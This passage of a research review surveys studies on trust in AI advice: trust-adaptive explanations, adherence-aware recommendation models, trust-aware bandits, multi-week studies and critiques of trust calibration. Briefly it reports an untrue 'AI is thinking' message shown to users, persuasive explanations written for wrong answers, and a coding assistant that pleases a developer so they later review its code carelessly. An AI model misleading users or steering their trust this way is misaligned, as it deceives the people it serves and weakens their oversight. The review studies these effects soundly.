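When the person and the AI already agree, the person nearly always keeps their answer, so only disagreements provide much evidence of reliance. Suppose the person answers two-option questions correctly 67% of the time, the AI does so 71% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They then disagree on about 43% of questions, or 13 out of 30. An ordinary chatbot has even less evidence, because it often sees neither the user's first opinion nor their final decision.

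### How trust affects the use of advice

In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, each participant worked through 30 problems. University graduates answered school science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for invented patients. Without help, the graduates were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%.

A program simulated the AI. For each problem, it drew a confidence level between 50% and 95% and gave the right answer with that probability, which made it right 71% of the time. Some graduates got an overconfident version that was right only 64% of the time. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 10 after every problem. Each condition had 30 graduates or 20 doctors. Few experiments in this field use experts. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices.

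Doctors who disagreed with the AI at first accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95, far stronger than the −0.21 that Zahedi found between trust and monitoring. But Srinivasan and Thomason first averaged people's behaviour at each level of trust, which removes most of the variation between people and problems, so the correlation doesn't mean that trust predicts a single choice well. Part of the correlation may also reflect lasting differences between trusting and sceptical people.

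Someone who knew that the AI's confidence was accurate would hardly need an overall level of trust in it. A graduate who is right 67% of the time should follow the AI whenever its confidence is above 67%, whatever happened on the last problem. If the graduate's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, this rule makes the graduate right about 76% of the time, more often than either would be alone.

### Changing the advice when trust is very low or very high

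Srinivasan and Thomason then had the AI change its behaviour when trust was very low or very high. When trust was 4 or lower, it added a short explanation supporting its answer. When trust was 9 or 10, it kept its answer but added a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons the answer might be wrong. The table shows the changes at those levels, counting only problems on which the person and the AI initially disagreed. The figures appear to be percentage points.

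| | Supporting explanation, low trust | Counter-explanation, high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected | 13 to 31 lower | – |
| Wrong advice accepted | – | 10 to 23 lower |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 10 to 19 higher | 8 to 20 higher |

The paper's main result is a reduction of up to 38% in "inappropriate reliance". This measure adds the rate of rejecting correct advice to the rate of accepting wrong advice, so it can reach 200%. The gains were also smaller when the researchers counted disagreements at every level of trust.

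Always giving explanations worked less well, and giving supporting explanations on every problem made the doctors less accurate. One likely reason is that the explanations also supported the AI's wrong answers. The researchers had asked a language model, GPT-4o, to write a convincing case for every option, even options it would not have chosen. So people who saw an explanation every time saw many misleading ones.

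The always-on condition is a better baseline than most of the robot experiments had, but no group got explanations at random moments. An explanation early in the session can also change who still has low trust later, so the low-trust moments in two groups may come from different kinds of people. When the researchers calculated averages for each person instead, most conditions had fewer than ten people with enough relevant disagreements to count.

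Making people with high trust wait ten seconds before their final answer also reduced over-reliance, even without giving them more information. Showing people with low trust a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help, and the message was untrue because the AI did no extra reasoning. Srinivasan and Thomason themselves oppose misleading users and recommend telling them that the assistant is modelling their trust.

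The last experiment replaced the simulated AI with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people used each version. The model reasoned through each question ten times and gave the most common answer. When trust was low, it also showed one line of reasoning that had led to that answer. When trust was high, it showed a line of reasoning that had led to the other answer, if any had.

| | Same behaviour throughout | Adapted to trust |
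|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

This version is also more honest, because the counter-argument is one the model had actually produced while working on the question.

None of these assistants plans ahead. They respond to the person's current trust without accounting for how an explanation will change it.

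### Estimating trust without asking

The assistants used trust ratings that each person had just given. Asking for the ratings didn't seem to change people's behaviour much, since accuracy was 61.9% when people rated their trust and 60.2% when they didn't. But few users would rate a chatbot after every answer.

Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried five ways to estimate trust from the record of the interaction. The AI's accuracy on the last five problems correlated at 0.35 with reported trust in new sessions. The correlation was 0.43 for a running average of its successes and failures and 0.51 for a fitted linear model.

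None of the five detected very low or very high trust well. Their F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, were never above 0.5. An assistant would score 0.5 if it missed half of the low-trust moments and half of its flags were wrong. It would often explain itself to people who already trusted it, or raise doubts with people who already doubted it. The gains with reported trust are therefore probably larger than an assistant could achieve with these estimates.

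### Advice that people may not follow

A separate line of research models whether people follow advice without modeling trust. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) adds an adherence level θ to an MDP. The person follows the recommendation with probability θ and otherwise does what they would usually do.

This can change what the adviser should recommend. Suppose a driver's usual route takes 30 minutes. A shortcut takes 20 if the driver also follows the advice at a second junction, but 50 if they fall back on habit there. Once the driver is on the shortcut, the expected time is

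20θ + 50(1 − θ) = 50 − 30θ.

This is less than 30 minutes only if θ is above two thirds. For a less obedient driver, taking the shortcut is still the best decision, but recommending it is bad advice.

In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) let adherence vary with the situation and the recommendation, and let the adviser stay silent. Each piece of advice carries a fixed penalty, β, so the adviser speaks only if advising now, and advising as well as possible afterwards, is worth at least β more than leaving the person alone for the rest of the task. A user who finds β hard to interpret can instead set a limit, such as three pieces of advice per task.

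They tested the method on a simple video game in which a bird collects stars and avoids walls. The simulated players followed most advice 90% of the time, but advice to climb steeply only 70%. With β at 0.3, the adviser mostly gave a star-chasing player no advice where there were many stars and few walls, and gave advice among the walls. It did roughly the reverse for a cautious player. Real players might follow advice less predictably than the simulated ones.

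*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) tested a learned policy that decided when to show people advice within a limited budget. The policy helped more when people followed the advice, and their trust ratings broadly matched how often they followed it.

### When adherence depends on past advice

If θ is fixed, the user is just as likely to follow the next warning after a hundred useless ones. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) allows θ to be unknown at the start but assumes it stays the same. Such an adviser would withhold good advice only because of a penalty or limit that someone has set by hand.

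In the model by Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, the reason comes from the user's reaction. The user follows advice with a probability equal to their engagement, which is hidden from the adviser. If the user would have been right anyway, the advice was redundant and

new engagement = (1 − η) × old engagement.

If the advice prevented a mistake, or the user ignored it and made one, then

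new engagement = old engagement + η × (1 − old engagement).

With η at 0.3, five redundant warnings reduce full engagement to 0.17. One useful warning then brings it back up to 0.42.

In the paper's simulations, the user is always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones, and the advice is never wrong. An adviser that treated engagement as fixed would have no reason to stay silent, so it would get the same results as one that always speaks. In an illustrative run of 100 decisions, the user was right 85% of the time with an adviser that always spoke, 91% with the POMDP policy and 77% without advice. In the paper's wider comparison, with the same settings for the user, the figures were 83.6%, 86.6% and 65.1%. Treating engagement as fixed therefore lost about three percentage points there, compared with 21.5 for giving no advice.

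Even those three points may not require tracking engagement. In nearly every setting Steyvers and Mayer tried, the planner gave advice about half the time, which was how often the situation was unfamiliar. In the remaining settings it always gave advice. A fixed rule of advising only in unfamiliar situations would probably do about as well. They haven't yet tested their assumptions about engagement on people, including the assumption that users know what they would have done without the advice.

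The loss can be much larger when the adviser is still learning what to recommend. Cai and Zhang (2024), in *Minimax-optimal trust-aware multi-armed bandits*, study an adviser that repeatedly recommends one of several options with unknown average rewards. They measure regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. A standard method, the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, keeps trying options that might still be good.

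In Cai and Zhang's model, the user follows a recommendation with a probability equal to their trust. Each user finds some options credible, and their trust is roughly the share of past recommendations that were among those options. This is the Beta model with equal gains for good and bad experience. As UCB tries out poor options, the user loses trust and stops listening, so the adviser can't use the best option even after finding it. Cai and Zhang prove that UCB's regret can grow almost in proportion to the number of rounds, *H*. If the user always obeyed, regret would grow only roughly as the square root of *H*.

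A two-stage method restores roughly the square-root rate. The adviser first recommends each option many times in a row and checks whether the user becomes more or less likely to comply. It then drops the options that reduce trust and runs UCB on the rest.

The guarantee applies only over very long periods. With the constants printed in the algorithm, the first stage alone takes nearly 9,000 recommendations for two options and nearly 10 million for ten. The method also relies on the user finding the best option credible from the start. If a patient dismisses the treatment that would help most, the adviser will learn to stop recommending it.

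### From one sitting to several weeks

The table-clearing task had five objects, and Zahedi and Sreedharan's office robot worked for ten rounds. Some other experiments were longer, with up to 100 trials, but lasted hours at most. The 30 science questions in *Adjust for Trust* took about 15 minutes.

Some studies only simulate a longer period. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), participants read logs of an assistant's week and rate their trust after days 2, 4 and 7. The assistant always completes its tasks correctly, but sometimes acts without the approval the user wanted. This helps separate trust in an assistant's skill from trust that it will follow instructions. But the participants don't use the assistant themselves, so the study doesn't show how trust changes over a week of real use.

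Studies that do follow people for weeks rarely resemble the planning models:

- For *Missing Pieces* (2024), gig drivers used an AI decision aid in their own work on seven days within a two-week period.
- *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) ran for five weeks with weekly surveys. It asked some participants to talk to an assigned AI for ten minutes a day about social and emotional matters.
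- *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) recruited 139 users of AI companions to talk to a new chatbot for four weeks, the minimum that earlier research suggests for seeing changes that don't follow a straight line.
- *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI in three waves.

The gig-driver study comes closest to the loop of advice and feedback, because drivers find out how much they earned on a shift. The two chatbot studies are about companionship and emotional support, where there may be no correct answer to reveal.

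The companion study recruited 139 people, but that figure doesn't show how many were still taking part in week four. Dropout matters more in a study lasting weeks than in a single session, because people who lose trust in an assistant may stop using it. Suppose half the users have a trust of 0.8 and half 0.4. If half of the low-trust group leaves, average trust among the remaining users rises from 0.60 to 0.67, even though no one's trust has changed.

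Trust over long use also seems to depend on more than an AI's record of right and wrong answers. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time, although they recognised its imperfections. Transparency, consistency and the professionals' own values also mattered.

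### Which assumptions survive?

Most trust dynamics models assume that people see whether the machine was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people don't see this. Participants answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. The model argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group.

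With feedback after each conversation, people sided with the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they sided with the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time, and the models' track records made no significant difference. Reliance started high and fell when people saw errors, much as it did in some of the evacuation experiments.

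A planner that assumes outcomes are visible would badly mispredict trust in the second case. Suppose an adviser is right 60% of the time, but the user notices only one mistake in four and counts the rest as successes, so the adviser appears to be right 90% of the time. With the gains of 10 and 20 used earlier in the Beta model, the user's trust settles at 0.82, whereas the planner, which counts every mistake, predicts 0.43.

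A single number for trust in an AI's competence may be enough to predict whether someone takes its advice. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), trust in a chatbot's competence was the only kind of trust that significantly predicted whether people relied on it, though only narrowly (p = 0.040). But a single number can't represent the people in the three-wave study, who came to see AI as more reliable while remaining wary about their data and about using AI for academic theses. It also can't distinguish a user who has seen a mistake from one who suspects a hidden motive. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, cite experiments in which people kept relying on capable partners who sometimes erred, but quickly withdrew from those who seemed deceptive.

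The assumption that a machine's ability is fixed suits a laboratory robot better than an assistant that its developer keeps updating. Suppose a user has consulted an assistant 200 times and it was right 90% of the time. In the Beta model with gains of 1, their trust is about 0.90. If an update reduces the assistant's accuracy to 60%, their trust is still 0.84 after another 50 consultations. Trust in this model changes less as experience accumulates, which makes the model accurate in one session but is a weakness over months. On a small scale, Jones and colleagues similarly found that people who had received four correct recommendations were easily persuaded by a false fifth one.

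The person's ability can change too. The adherence models assume that a person's skill at deciding alone, which matters when they ignore advice, stays constant. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* notes that this skill may decline over months of relying on AI, and that measures of trust and reliance may not show the decline. It cites a study of chess players who improved or stagnated depending on how they used AI feedback. An adviser designed to preserve this skill would sometimes stay silent to give the user practice, but none of these models includes the benefit of practice.

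### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* argues that researchers apply trust calibration to decisions it doesn't fit. In its example, a hiker reaches a fork in fog with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly says that the left path is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and is injured. The hiker's trust matched the tool's accuracy, but accuracy about the distance wasn't the main issue. The hiker could also have waited, turned back or asked someone with more experience.

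The paper borrows decision theory's distinction between small-world problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known, and large-world problems, where people may not know all the options or even what they want. Calibration needs a correct answer to compare the AI's advice with, and large-world problems may not have one. An adviser can also change the user's goals, which changes the standard for judging its advice.

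The best reply to the critique is that calibration needs a more precise definition. Ziyang Guo and colleagues (2024) specify what each outcome is worth and compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Hullman and colleagues (2025) add that a study can describe what people did, but has little basis for calling it a mistake unless the problem is fully specified. For the hiker, the payoffs would have to include shelter and the risk of injury, and the shorter path might then no longer be the right recommendation. The counterargument is that this works only once somebody has settled what the problem is.

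Both sides are right about different decisions. Science questions and diagnoses with a known answer are small-world problems, so it makes sense to say that a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI relied on it too much. When a person is deciding whether to change careers, there is no known correct answer to compare the advice with, so the adviser's accuracy may not be defined.

The critique applies even more strongly to planners than to trust questionnaires, because a planner can't choose an action until somebody has specified its rewards. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues propose rewarding an assistant for how a whole series of interactions turns out, including whether the user keeps checking its work. That would discourage a coding assistant from pleasing a developer today in a way that makes the developer review its code carelessly next month. But someone still has to decide what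 counts as a good series, and the developer's view of that may change during it.
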